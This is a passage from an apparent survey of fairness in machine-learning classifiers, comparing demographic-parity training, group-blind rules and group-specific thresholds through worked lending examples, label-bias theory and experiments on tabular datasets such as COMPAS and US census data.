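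**Group hidden, with a proxy.** Suppose the model also receives a feature that is unrelated to repayment. In the bottom band, 10 of A's 30 members and 35 of B's 50 members have it. In the other two bands it is equally common in both groups, though the solution would be the same if it were as unevenly spread there too. The lender can close the gap by approving 80% of the people in the bottom band who have the feature, which is 8 of the 10 in A and 28 of the 35 in B. Both groups then have 78 approvals, and accuracy is 62.2%.

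The table shows the chance of approval for people in the bottom band, all of whom have a 45% probability of repaying.

| Rule | A with the feature (10 people) | A without it (20) | B with the feature (35) | B without it (15) | Selection rates, A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70%, 50% | 64% |
| Group known | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 70%, 70% | 63% |
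| Group hidden, with proxy | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 78%, 78% | 62.2% |
| Group hidden, no proxy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100%, 100% | 60% |

With the proxy, the third rule rejects all 15 members of B without the feature, although they belong to the group that parity was meant to help. Open thresholds would have given each of them a 40% chance of a loan. The third rule also approves 8 members of A who are no more likely to repay than those 15. It benefits people who resemble the typical member of B, whichever group they belong to.

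However, relying on estimated group membership does not always lead to unequal treatment. Without the proxy, the band still carries some information about group, because only 30 of the 80 people in the bottom band belong to A. The formula uses that information to lower the bottom band's cut-off, yet everyone gets a loan. That rule treats all applicants alike, but it ignores the predictions.

The proxy raises accuracy from 60% to 62.2%, although it contains no information about repayment and would not make an unconstrained model more accurate. Lipton and colleagues warned that parity training gives practitioners a reason to add features like this, which predict the protected attribute but not necessarily the outcome.

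When the groups are the same size, the extra penalty δ that the reductions approach puts on approvals in A equals 2λ. With the proxy, the multiplier λ is 0.09, so δ is 0.18, far below the point at which training labels start to flip. So in this example, group-dependent weights alone are enough to move the cut-offs to those of the best rule.

Exact parity is also stricter than many practical standards. To reach the 80% ratio when the group is known, the lender needs to approve only 6 people from B's bottom band, and accuracy falls to 63.7%. If the group is hidden and the lender has no proxy for it, a lottery that approves about 23% of everyone in the bottom band still reaches the ratio, with an accuracy of 63.1%. The lottery ignores group, and nobody is rejected while an applicant with a lower score is approved. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy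 by at least as much as the one before. In the lending example, each point of reduction lowers accuracy by the same amount, because everyone whose decision changes has the same score.

### Reordering within a group

Openly using a separate threshold for each group always preserves the order of people within a group. Group-blind rules generally cannot guarantee this. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the ordinary predictions violate parity and no one's group can be determined with certainty from their features, then any group-blind score that satisfies parity must reverse or tie some pairs of people in the same group whose ordinary predictions differed.

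The lending example has only ties, but a finer model would produce reversals. At a multiplier of 0.09, the cut-off in the bottom band is 0.45 for people with the feature and about 0.51 for those without it. If the finer model put one member of B without the feature at 0.49 and another with it at 0.46, and the cut-offs stayed the same, the lender would approve the person at 0.46 and reject the person at 0.49. This change in who ranks above whom among members of the same group is called within-group reordering.

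An applicant would have a stronger complaint if they lost a loan they had under the unconstrained rule while a lower-scoring member of the same group gained one. Divol and Gaucher show that the best group-blind classifier produces such cases unless it only adds approvals or only removes them. The lending example is an exception because every rule in the table keeps all of the original 120 approvals. With continuous scores, there are usually people on both sides of the original cut-off close enough to it for their decisions to change. Within both groups, those who look like A then lose approvals and those who look like B gain them.

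Gaucher and colleagues proved that when a lender knows each applicant's group, it can compute one fair score and get the best fair classifier for any level of caution by changing only the cutoff. Divol and Gaucher found that this can fail when the group is hidden. The optimal rule may then reject someone when the lender's standard is low but accept the same person when the standard is higher and fewer people are accepted.

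### Why open thresholds are at least as accurate

Lipton and colleagues concluded that a group-blind rule cannot be more accurate than a rule that openly sets a threshold for each group, if both rules select the same share of A and the same share of B.

This is because, for a given number of approvals in each group, open thresholds select the people most likely to repay. Any other rule with the same numbers replaces some of them with people from the same group who are no more likely to repay. Each replacement lowers expected accuracy or leaves it unchanged. In the finer version of the example, approving the member of B at 0.49 instead of the one at 0.46 would increase the expected number of correct decisions by 0.06.

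In the original version of the example, the lender with open thresholds is more accurate only because it can stop at selecting 70% of each group. If it also selected 78%, its accuracy would be 62.2%, the same as the group-blind lender's, because everyone in the bottom band is equally likely to repay. The group-blind lender has to approve more people because its proxy also picks out members of A, and each of those approvals has to be offset by another in B.

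The theorem also holds if a lender must still approve every member of B whom the unconstrained rule approves. Lipton and colleagues show that this requirement limits how high B's threshold can go, but the best rule still uses one threshold per group. A group-blind rule cannot easily meet the requirement, because it doesn't use group membership as an input.

Lipton and colleagues argue from these results that a policy-maker who wants equal selection rates can achieve them with fewer side effects by openly setting group-specific thresholds, which also make the preference easier to understand. Their argument is about accuracy and transparency and does not establish whether the law allows such thresholds.

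### When separate treatment benefits every group

In the lending example, open thresholds help B but not A. Using group membership can also improve predictions for everyone when the same feature means different things in different groups. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *To Split or Not to Split*, without requiring equal selection rates. They compared one group-blind classifier with "split" classifiers, where a separate model is trained and used for each group.

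Suppose, for example, that half of each group has some feature. In group A, people with it repay 80% of the time and people without it 40% of the time. In group B, these rates are reversed. If the groups are of equal size, a group-blind lender sees a repayment rate of 60% with or without the feature, approves everybody and is right 60% of the time in each group. A lender with a separate model for each group would approve the people with the feature in A and those without it in B. It would be right 70% of the time in each group and would approve 50% of each.

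Wang and colleagues define the benefit of splitting as the improvement for whichever group the model serves worst:

benefit = min over h of max(L_A(h), L_B(h)) − max(min over h of L_A(h), min over h of L_B(h))

where L_A(h) and L_B(h) are the average losses of a classifier h in the two groups. In the first term, a single classifier has to serve both groups. In the second, each group gets its own best classifier. The benefit can never be negative, and with enough data splitting harms neither group on average. It helps most when the relation between features and outcomes differs between groups but the features themselves have similar distributions. If the distributions are very different, a group-blind model can already tell from the features which relation applies, so splitting adds little.

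The guarantee does not hold when data is limited. A separate model for a group with few records may overfit those records and perform badly on new people, whereas a shared model could also learn from the larger group's data.

Given this finding, ignoring group membership may not be the neutral choice. Wang and colleagues are thinking of fields such as medicine, where using a patient's sex or age to improve a diagnosis can be legal and ethical. The finding does not support demographic parity itself, because separate models may widen or narrow the gap in selection rates. In the original lending example, using separate models has no benefit, because a band means the same thing in both groups.

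### What the results assume

The derivations assume that the true probabilities of repayment and of group membership are known, but lenders have to estimate them. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that small or unrepresentative datasets can make the gains from thresholds hard to achieve in practice. If a model underestimates how likely some members of B are to repay, a cut-off applied to its scores no longer selects the best candidates in B, and a group-blind method that happened to rank B's members better could be more accurate.

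Risk estimates can also mislead when someone deliberately withholds information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant, in a setting where 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend. The decision-maker uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a risk of 20%. The scores are correct on average in each category, and the same 30% cut-off applies to everyone, yet the decision-maker detains only black defendants, those in the 40% group. A uniform threshold is therefore a good standard of equal treatment only if the scores use the available information equally well for all groups.

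The theorems also depend on what the decision-maker is trying to maximise. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) notes that the result of Corbett-Davies and colleagues and a later extension are limited to "immediate utility", which counts the direct benefits and harms of each decision. For demographic parity, Gaucher and colleagues show that when the group is known, group-specific thresholds remain optimal for a wider family of measures, including the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct rejections. None of these measures includes long-term effects, such as how a neighbourhood changes when more of its residents can borrow.

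The theorems also apply only if training reaches the optimum. Methods that constrain only a stand-in for the gap in selection rates, or that use linear models, may miss parity or lose more accuracy than necessary. They may also reorder people more than the best rule would, or less if they cannot make full use of the proxies. The theorems therefore cannot establish how any particular parity-trained model treats people.

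"Accurate" here means agreeing with the recorded labels. The recorded repayment probability in B's bottom band is 0.45, so approving 20 people from that band lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 2. If the records understate repayment in B and the true probability in that band is 0.55, the same 20 approvals raise the expected number by 2.

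## When the recorded labels are biased

Defenders of parity training can answer its critics by pointing to label bias. If the records understate one group's qualifications, a single cut-off treats equally qualified people differently, and a correction that depends on group may restore equal treatment.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a widely used US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. The health system had historically spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. With a single cut-off, a black patient would have to be sicker than a white patient to qualify for help.

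### Bias that shifts a whole group

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, worked out which correction suits each kind of bias. In their example, a model uses sex and years of education, x, to predict whether someone has a high income. Men and women with the same education are equally capable, but women earn 10% less because of societal bias. The model learns this from the data and gives men a score of x/50 and women a score of 0.9x/50.

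With a cut-off of 0.5, men need more than 25 years of education to be selected and women need almost 28. These numbers are only illustrative. A man and a woman with 26 years each score 0.52 and about 0.47, so the model selects only the man. Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.45 would select everyone with more than 25 years. For any cut-off τ for men, the matching cut-off for women is 9τ/10.

Goethals and colleagues then asked when separate cut-offs can undo a bias completely. Let p be the probability of a positive label in a fair world and S the score learned from biased records. The best rules in the fair world approve everyone whose p is above some cut-off. The theorem is that group-specific thresholds on S can reproduce all of these rules if and only if, for almost any two members of the same group,

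p(x) < p(x′) implies S(x) < S(x′)

so that the bias keeps the order within each group.

If the bias preserves the order of a group's members, those with the highest p also have the highest S, so some threshold on S selects the same people as a fair cut-off on p. If the bias has reversed two members, a fair cut-off between their values of p would approve the one with the lower S and reject the one with the higher S, which no threshold on S can do.

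Reordering people within a group therefore makes sense only if the recorded labels are biased against some members relative to others. For example, if an employer underrates mothers but not other women, a lower cut-off for all women would also help many who were not underrated. Goethals and colleagues point out that many popular methods reorder people within groups without explicitly assuming any such bias.

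The theorem supports openly setting a separate threshold for each group better than it supports group-blind parity training. Suppose that in the lending example, the true probability of repayment in the bottom band is 0.55 for B and 0.45 for A, but the records give 0.45 for both. Then all 50 members of B in that band should get loans, and none of the 30 members of A should. The group-blind rule with a proxy approves only 28 of the 50, although the records understate the chances of all 50 equally, and it also approves 8 members of A. Separate thresholds could approve exactly the right people, but even this correction would not produce demographic parity, because the selection rates would be 70% for A and 100% for B.

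### Reweighting to recover the true labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a method for estimating the size of the correction from the biased records alone. They assume that each person has a true probability of a positive label, y_true, and that whoever labelled the records tried to be accurate but was biased by some fixed amount. Formally, the biased label function y_bias is the one closest to y_true among all those with that amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It follows that

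y_bias(y | x) ∝ y_true(y | x) × exp(−λ c(x, y))

where c expresses the fairness constraint and λ the strength of the bias. For demographic parity, c is zero for negative labels and takes the same value for every positive label in a group. The bias therefore multiplies the odds of a positive label by one constant for everybody in A and by another for everybody in B. This leaves the order within each group intact, so by the theorem of Goethals and colleagues, group-specific thresholds could correct it.

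Weighting the training records can correct for this bias. Suppose bias has cut the recorded odds of repayment in B by a third and left A's unchanged. The lender can give B's recorded repayers a weight of 0.6 and B's recorded defaulters 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 and so reverses the cut. In the bottom band, repayers then carry a weight of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and defaulters 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, so a model learns a repayment probability of 0.27/0.49, or about 0.55. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of applicant count for more than others.

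Nobody can observe λ directly, so the algorithm finds it much as the reductions approach finds its multipliers, by repeatedly adjusting it to narrow the gap in selection rates and retraining the model. In effect, it estimates how biased the labels are from how far the model is from parity. This works only if the true labels satisfy parity exactly, as Jiang and Nachum assume. If the groups really differ, the algorithm will still push the selection rates together, but it will correct for a real difference as if it were bias.

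The researchers tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with known true labels. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then encouraged the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the rate in the true labels. Its accuracy on true labels was 96.16%, compared with 88.18% for an uncorrected model and 97.85% for one trained on the true labels. The method recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false labels, but the researchers knew the correct rate of 2s, and an employer or lender doesn't know the corresponding rate for its applicants.

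On five datasets about people and communities, errors could be measured only against the recorded labels. Measured this way, imposing parity on US census income data raised the error rate from 14.15% to 16.51%. It is unclear from this increase whether the new decisions were closer to the truth.

### Simulations with known true labels

To measure accuracy against true labels, researchers have to introduce the bias themselves. Wick, Panda and Tristan did this in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They generated some data from scratch, with true labels that were independent of the protected attribute. They also used COMPAS, a set of records about defendants in Broward County, Florida. They treated its record of reoffending as the truth and added biased labels. They trained models on the biased labels, with and without parity methods, and tested them on both sets of labels.

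The models with more equal selection rates were sometimes less accurate than the unconstrained model when measured against the biased labels, which is the usual finding. They were more accurate when measured against the true labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more label bias. This result depends on the true labels being independent of group. They are not independent in the original COMPAS data, where parity lowered accuracy even against the true labels when little label bias was added, and raised it only when the added bias was large enough.

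Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can look circular, since they assume that the true labels satisfy parity and then find that enforcing parity makes a model more accurate on those labels. They answer that random decisions also satisfy parity, so the gain in accuracy was not guaranteed. That is fair, but the simulations cannot show how often real groups have equal true outcomes, and Wick and colleagues leave practitioners to judge whether the assumption fits their case.

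The results were worse with selection bias, which arises when the people in the records do not represent the population. Wick and colleagues made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. Two methods that enforced parity on those data, a penalty and reweighing, overcompensated and disadvantaged the other group. A third method applied its parity penalty to unlabelled data without selection bias and kept selection rates almost equal.

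Favier and colleagues proved why this happens. Suppose, for example, that A and B each consist of 50 strong candidates, 40 of whom succeed, and 50 weak ones, 10 of whom succeed. Half of B's successful candidates are missing from the records, which leaves 30 strong and 45 weak candidates in B's data. A rule that approves every strong candidate selects 50% of each full group, but only 40% of B's recorded candidates. To equalise the recorded rates at 50%, the rule would also have to approve one in six of B's weak candidates. In the full population, it would then select 58% of B and 50% of A.

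Favier and colleagues showed that the reweighing formula exactly reverses one form of selection bias, but in their experiments with artificial data, reweighing corrected selection bias less well than they expected. They suspect that random forests, the type of model they used, respond only weakly to weights.

When labels are wrong, fairness criteria that use them can also harm one group without helping the other. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, studied constraints that require equal true positive rates, meaning that a model must find the same share of the qualified people in each group. In one of their examples, A's labels are all correct and a quarter of B's are wrong. Without the constraint, the classifier that best fits the combined records finds all the truly qualified people in A and two-thirds of those in B. With the constraint,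 the best-fitting classifier finds half of those in A and still two-thirds of those in B. Measured against the recorded labels, however, both rates are 50%, so the classifier appears fair.

Demographic parity avoids this error because wrong labels do not affect the measurement of selection rates. Wrong labels still affect which members of each group a model selects.

### What makes two people alike

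Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish people's real qualities (the "construct space") from what the data record about them (the "observed space"). Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions, can apply in either space. In the income example, a man who scores 0.52 and a woman who scores 0.47 are identical in the construct space but differ in the observed space. Separate cut-offs satisfy individual fairness in the construct space but violate it in the observed space.

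Benítez-Peña and colleagues also warn that individual fairness can perpetuate inequality if the similarity measure reflects past bias. So people who disagree about parity may all believe that similar people should be treated alike, but have different views of who is similar.

A toy dataset from Favier and colleagues shows how much depends on whether the labels are biased. It records how many candidates with each degree had a favourable outcome.

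| | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 of 10 | 24 of 32 | 21 of 21 |
| Women | 0 of 20 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 |

Suppose an employer wants candidates with at least a 60% chance of success. If the records are accurate, it should choose men with a master's or a doctorate and women with a doctorate, which selects 84% of the men and 24% of the women.

At every degree level in the table, women's recorded success rate is two-thirds of men's. Someone who believes that men and women with the same degree are equally qualified could explain this gap by a bias that recorded a third of women's successes as failures. A cut-off of 40% for women would correct for that bias. The employer would then also select women with a master's, which would bring the share of women selected to 46%.

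Demographic parity at the men's rate would also require selecting 14 of the 20 women with a bachelor's degree, although no man or woman with only that degree succeeded. Defending this as a correction would mean arguing that the degrees are misleading, for instance because women had less access to postgraduate study. That would be a claim about bias in the features, which one cannot settle from a record of outcomes by degree.

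The phrase "we're all equal" can hide this difference because it has two meanings. Wick and colleagues, following Friedler and colleagues, use it for the assumption that true outcomes are independent of group. Favier and colleagues use it for the weaker assumption that people with the same features have the same chance of success regardless of group. Only the first assumption guarantees that groups have equal true success rates, and even equal success rates need not justify equal selection rates.

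### Evidence about the labels

Suppose a lender failed to record the same share of B's repayments in every band, and all its other records are correct. If the share is 5%, the true repayment probability in B's bottom band is 0.45/0.95, or 0.47, so the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 still gives the right decisions. If the share is 11%, the probability is just above 0.5, and the lender should approve everyone in B. The two groups' true repayment rates are then equal, but the most accurate rule approves 100% of B and 70% of A.

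A lender who imposes parity and keeps group A's 70 approvals would approve 70% of group B in both cases, so achieving parity is no evidence that a correction was needed or that it was the right size.

The records themselves can sometimes rule out an explanation. Favier and colleagues consider label errors that depend only on a person's group and true outcome. If the groups have the same true success rate, it must lie in the following range for each group:

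from 1 − P(negative)/max P(negative | x) to P(positive)/max P(positive | x)

The maximum is over the features x, and all the probabilities are recorded ones within the group. In the lending example, the true repayment rate could be anywhere from 34% to 79% for A and from 21% to 71% for B. These ranges overlap, so the true rates could be equal. In the dataset of degrees, the true success rate could only be 71% for men and between 27% and 41% for women, so the true rates cannot be equal under this kind of label bias.

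Passing the test shows only that bias is possible. Favier and colleagues found that many amounts of bias can usually explain the same records, each with its own thresholds, so a designer cannot choose among them without outside information. They concede that the test needs exact probabilities and that its conditions are too strict for real data.

Which outside information is useful depends on the case. For the health-care algorithm, researchers could compare risk scores with a direct measure of patients' health. For hiring, they can run an audit study, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the protected attribute. The applicants are equally qualified by design, so a difference in callback rates between groups is evidence of discrimination.

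Sariola, Button and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), used an audit in which economists sent about 40,000 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Sariola and colleagues randomly deleted older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate, then trained models to predict callbacks. Each model selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores.

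The researchers measured the false positive rate, the share of applicants labelled "no callback" whom the model selected. With the recorded labels, a random forest appeared to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points. To repair the test labels, the researchers estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then changed labels in pairs, one younger applicant's and one older applicant's, until the two groups had equal callback rates. With the repaired test labels, the same random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5 points. When the researchers repaired the training labels too, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points.

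This is good evidence that equalising callback rates in the training data does not remove the bias from individual labels. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the repair relabels people by group. If a model selects a younger applicant and the repair changes that applicant's label to "no callback", a correct selection is counted as a false positive. The audit shows that equally qualified groups received unequal callbacks, but not which applicants would have been called back without discrimination. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they lack ground truth about applicants' quality. They also measured false positives rather than selection rates, so the experiment does not directly test demographic parity.

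An audit of this kind can justify equal selection rates for its fictitious applicants because the researchers made the groups equally qualified. An employer who wants to apply the same standard to real applicants also needs evidence about how qualifications are distributed among them.

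## Experiments on tabular data: whose decisions change

To find out whom a parity method affects, researchers train one model with the method and one without it, then compare their decisions about the same people. A decision can change because the method gives one group more favourable treatment than another at the same score, or because it reorders people within a group. It can also change by chance, because training involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting values. Even two models trained without the method will give some people different decisions.

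The experiments that follow individuals most closely date from 2018 to 2024 and use small models on a few standard datasets. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover more data but mostly report totals for whole groups.

### Hair length and graduate admissions

In an early experiment, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. Men had about 11 years of work experience on average and women about 5. An applicant's chance of having been hired depended only on experience. It was 50% at 10.2 years and about 99% at 12. Hair length had no effect on hiring, but women's hair was on average more than twice as long as men's.

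An unconstrained classifier trained on these records set a cut-off on experience and hired far more men. A group-blind classifier trained with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by requiring less experience of applicants with longer hair. Compared with the unconstrained classifier, it turned down several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired several more men because theirs was long.

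The constrained classifier treats the groups differently and also reorders people within each group. Random seeds cannot explain this, because a linear classifier of this kind has a single best solution for a given set of records. But hair length was the only feature besides experience that the classifier could use to meet the constraint, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism without showing how common it is in real data.

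For a more realistic test, Lipton and colleagues used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men's and women's admission rates were within 1% of each other, so the researchers added bias by changing the labels of 25% of the admitted women to "reject". They trained an unconstrained and a constrained logistic regression on half of the records and compared the models' decisions on the other half. Neither model was given the applicants' sex.

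The other features, such as country and research interests, revealed little about sex. A separate model trained to predict sex from them had an AUC of 0.59, meaning that it would rate a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The constrained model still used this weak signal. Of the 43 applicants who lost admission, 5 were women, and all 5 had records that looked more like a typical man's. Many of those who gained admission were men whose records looked more like a typical woman's. The changes mostly affected applicants near the cut-off, and about 4,000 decisions stayed the same.

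The group-blind method took admission away from five women in one split of the data, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. The result is still a problem for defenders of group-blind training, because the labels were biased against women and parity was close to the right target. The bias added to the data multiplied every woman's recorded chance of admission by 0.75. This did not change how women ranked against each other, so a cut-off of 0.375 for women and 0.5 for men would have undone it.

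The constraint also fell well short of parity. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6%, and no setting of the method raised it further. Open thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further loss in accuracy of less than 1%.

### Open thresholds on five public datasets

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table shows the ratio of selection rates, with the open thresholds set to match the constrained model's accuracy.

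| Dataset | Protected attribute | Unconstrained | Group-blind constraint | Open thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income | sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On the credit data, the constraint made the ratio slightly worse and cut accuracy from 82% to 74%. The researchers attribute this to the method's covariance approximation. They call credit the only exception, but the ratio also fell on the income data.

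These failures are evidence against one early method, not against group-blind training in general. Open thresholds do better in the last column partly because ignoring group membership is an inherent disadvantage and partly because this method's approximation is weak. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Changes of rank within groups

In 2024, Goethals and colleagues measured within-group reordering directly. They applied seven methods, at default settings, to five datasets and compared the results with a small neural network trained only for accuracy. Four of the methods produce new scores:

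- Learning fair representations replaces people's features with a new description meant to conceal their group.
- The disparate impact remover edits the features to reduce the influence of the protected attribute.
- Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that tries to guess the protected attribute.
- The meta fair classifier takes a fairness criterion as part of its input and optimises for it.

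To compare two rankings of the same people, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half of them and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Each cell below gives τ within the protected group, then within the other group.

| Dataset | Fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
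|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| COMPAS | 0.15, 0.53 | 0.88, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| Dutch census | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.81, 0.91 | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Law students | 0.62, 0.52 | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.91 | −0.87, −0.74 |
| School pupils | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.84, 0.79 |

A τ of 0.78 among women in the US census data means that adversarial debiasing reversed the order of about 11% of pairs of women. The learning fair representations method left an essentially random order in both censuses. The negative values for law students probably reflect a technical fault, since those scores had an AUC of 0.12 and reversing them would have given a good model.

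Reordering sometimes improved the ranking. In the US census data, adversarial debiasing raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.83 among women and from 0.83 to 0.84 among men. A parity method should not be able to improve on a well-trained model's ranking, so the original network, which the researchers had not tuned, could probably have ranked people better. Part of the reordering may therefore come from comparing two imperfect networks. This matters less on the Dutch data. The disparate impact remover also requires retraining the network, yet τ stayed at 0.99, so retraining alone probably does not explain the τ of 0.81 for women under adversarial debiasing.

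The other three methods change decisions without changing the scores, so their τ is 1 by construction. Threshold optimisation applies group-specific thresholds. Reject option classification reverses the least certain decisions, rejecting members of the advantaged group just above the cut-off and approving members of the other group just below it. This has the same effect as group-specific thresholds, so both methods preserve the order within each group. Equalized-odds post-processing picks at random whose decisions to reverse. Someone with a very high score can therefore be rejected while a lower-scoring member of the same group stays approved, and τ does not reflect this.

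The number of people selected also varied widely. In the US census data, 23.9% of people had a high income and the original network selected 24.7%. Reject option classification selected 39.3%, and learning fair representations selected 0.5%. A model that selects almost nobody has almost no gap between groups. Learning fair representations was also right 76.6% of the time, because most people in the data have low incomes. But a bank with a fixed number of loans to give could not use it. Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods by the scores they assign and choosing cut-offs afterwards.

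### Similar parity, different people

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, asked whether methods that reach similar parity change decisions about the same people. On each of five datasets, they trained an unconstrained neural network and applied five methods: open thresholds, reject option classification, adversarial debiasing, learning fair representations and the reductions approach. They listed the people for whom each method changed the decision.

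Of the people whose decisions were changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had them changed by every method in any dataset, and fewer than 2% did in the credit default data. But the overlap is bound to be small when one method changes far fewer decisions than another. On the credit data, reject option classification changed 0.42% of decisions and the reductions approach changed 18.41%, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 2.3% even if the reductions approach had changed every decision that reject option classification did. The US census data offer a better test, because each method changed between 9% and 19% of decisions, but the methods still differed in accuracy. The reductions approach was right 77% of the time on those data, against 82% to 83% for three of the others.

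Methods that reached nearly the same parity also changed selection rates in different ways. In the US census data, the unconstrained network selected 28% of men and 9% of women. Reject option classification cut the men's rate to 9% and left the women's unchanged. Learning fair representations cut the men's rate to 17% and raised the women's to 18%. A method's settings matter too. Reject option classification selected about 9% of people here, but 39% when Goethals and colleagues applied it to the same census data.

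Some changes did not help parity, because a man gained or a woman lost. These made up more than 37% of the changes that the reductions approach made to the census decisions, and 15% of those from learning fair representations. In theory, such changes occur when a group-blind model relies on proxies, but Krco and colleagues assumed that methods could use the protected attribute throughout, so proxies may not be the cause. Even when selection rates were equal overall, they still differed among people under 26. The ratio of selection rates in this age group stayed below 50% under every method except reject option classification, which did slightly better.

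Krco and colleagues conclude that the choice between models with the same accuracy and parity is arbitrary. A designer who compares only those two measures has no basis for choosing, yet the choice determines which man loses a loan, or whether a woman gains one instead. Nobody can give the man a reason for it. The argument is weaker against openly setting a separate threshold for each group, because a man who loses a loan that way can be told that he had one of the lowest scores among the men approved before. The argument also applies to unconstrained models, since equally accurate ones also differ in their decisions about individuals.

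### How much of the change is chance

Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. The table shows the share of decisions on the US census data that differed from the unconstrained network's.

| Method | Changed in an average run | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open thresholds | 8.57% | 8.49% |
| Reject option classification | 11.17% | 11.17% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% | 4.15% |
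| Fair representations | 11.66% | 2.40% |
| Reductions approach | 18.89% | 0.06% |

Open thresholds and reject option classification adjust one finished network, so they change decisions almost entirely by treating groups differently. They don't reorder people, and chance plays little part. For methods that train a new model, most of the people affected in one run were unaffected in at least one other. With the reductions approach, almost nobody's decision changed in every run, probably because its classifier is randomised. On COMPAS, however, it changed 31.1% of decisions on average, and the same 29.7% changed in every run.

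The figures for the newly trained models mix the effect of parity with the effect of retraining, because the comparison is always with a single unconstrained network. Retraining that network would also have changed some decisions. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) proposes measuring this instability by self-consistency, the probability that two models produced by the same training process on different data samples agree about a given person. With random forests on COMPAS, about 20% of predictions had a self-consistency of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). In German credit records, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that 12% of predictions flip on average among models with an error tolerance of 0.02.

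Those shares are as large as many of the changes in the table, although they come from other models and datasets. To separate the effect of parity from chance, researchers would need to train many models with parity and many without it, then compare how often each kind approves a given person.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that methods which optimise only for accuracy and group fairness can make equally good models differ more in their predictions for the same person. They propose combining several models into one, which provably makes predictions more consistent.

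A random seed has no connection with race or sex, so this kind of arbitrariness is not in itself disparate treatment, but it can still affect one group more than another. Decisions change most often for people near the cut-off, and in the German credit data and a health dataset, the disadvantaged group tends to be closer to it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* warns that optimising for fairness in such cases widens the gap between groups in how often they receive arbitrary predictions.

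### Group totals in newer studies

Changing only the random seed can also shift a model's measured fairness substantially, according to research reviewed in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023). A single run is therefore weak evidence that a method works. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues ran eight methods 20 times each on 32 tasks and counted only statistically significant changes. The advantaged group's selection rate fell in 52% of the 256 combinations of method and task and rose in 7%. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%.

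These experiments are good evidence that fairness methods on tabular data usually take approvals from one group and give them to another. Earlier studies of image and text models had found that both groups tended to lose. Another experiment applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original model for everyone else, so the advantaged group lost nothing. But this requires using different models for different groups at decision time, which is disparate treatment under the technical definition.

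Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's open thresholds in eight evaluations, covering areas that include criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two of the evaluations use the same law-school data, so there are seven independent sources. Each evaluation used two or three models, which gave 21 cases in total. The thresholds narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 5 points.

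Those counts make thresholds look less reliable than they are. Four of the five failures at the high end came from groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The COMPAS test set, for instance, contained one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants. With such small groups excluded, thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure was with a random forest that had memorised its training records, so cut-offs chosen on those records did not work well for new people. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records, the gap fell from 24 points to under 1. The harm at the low end was small; the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points.
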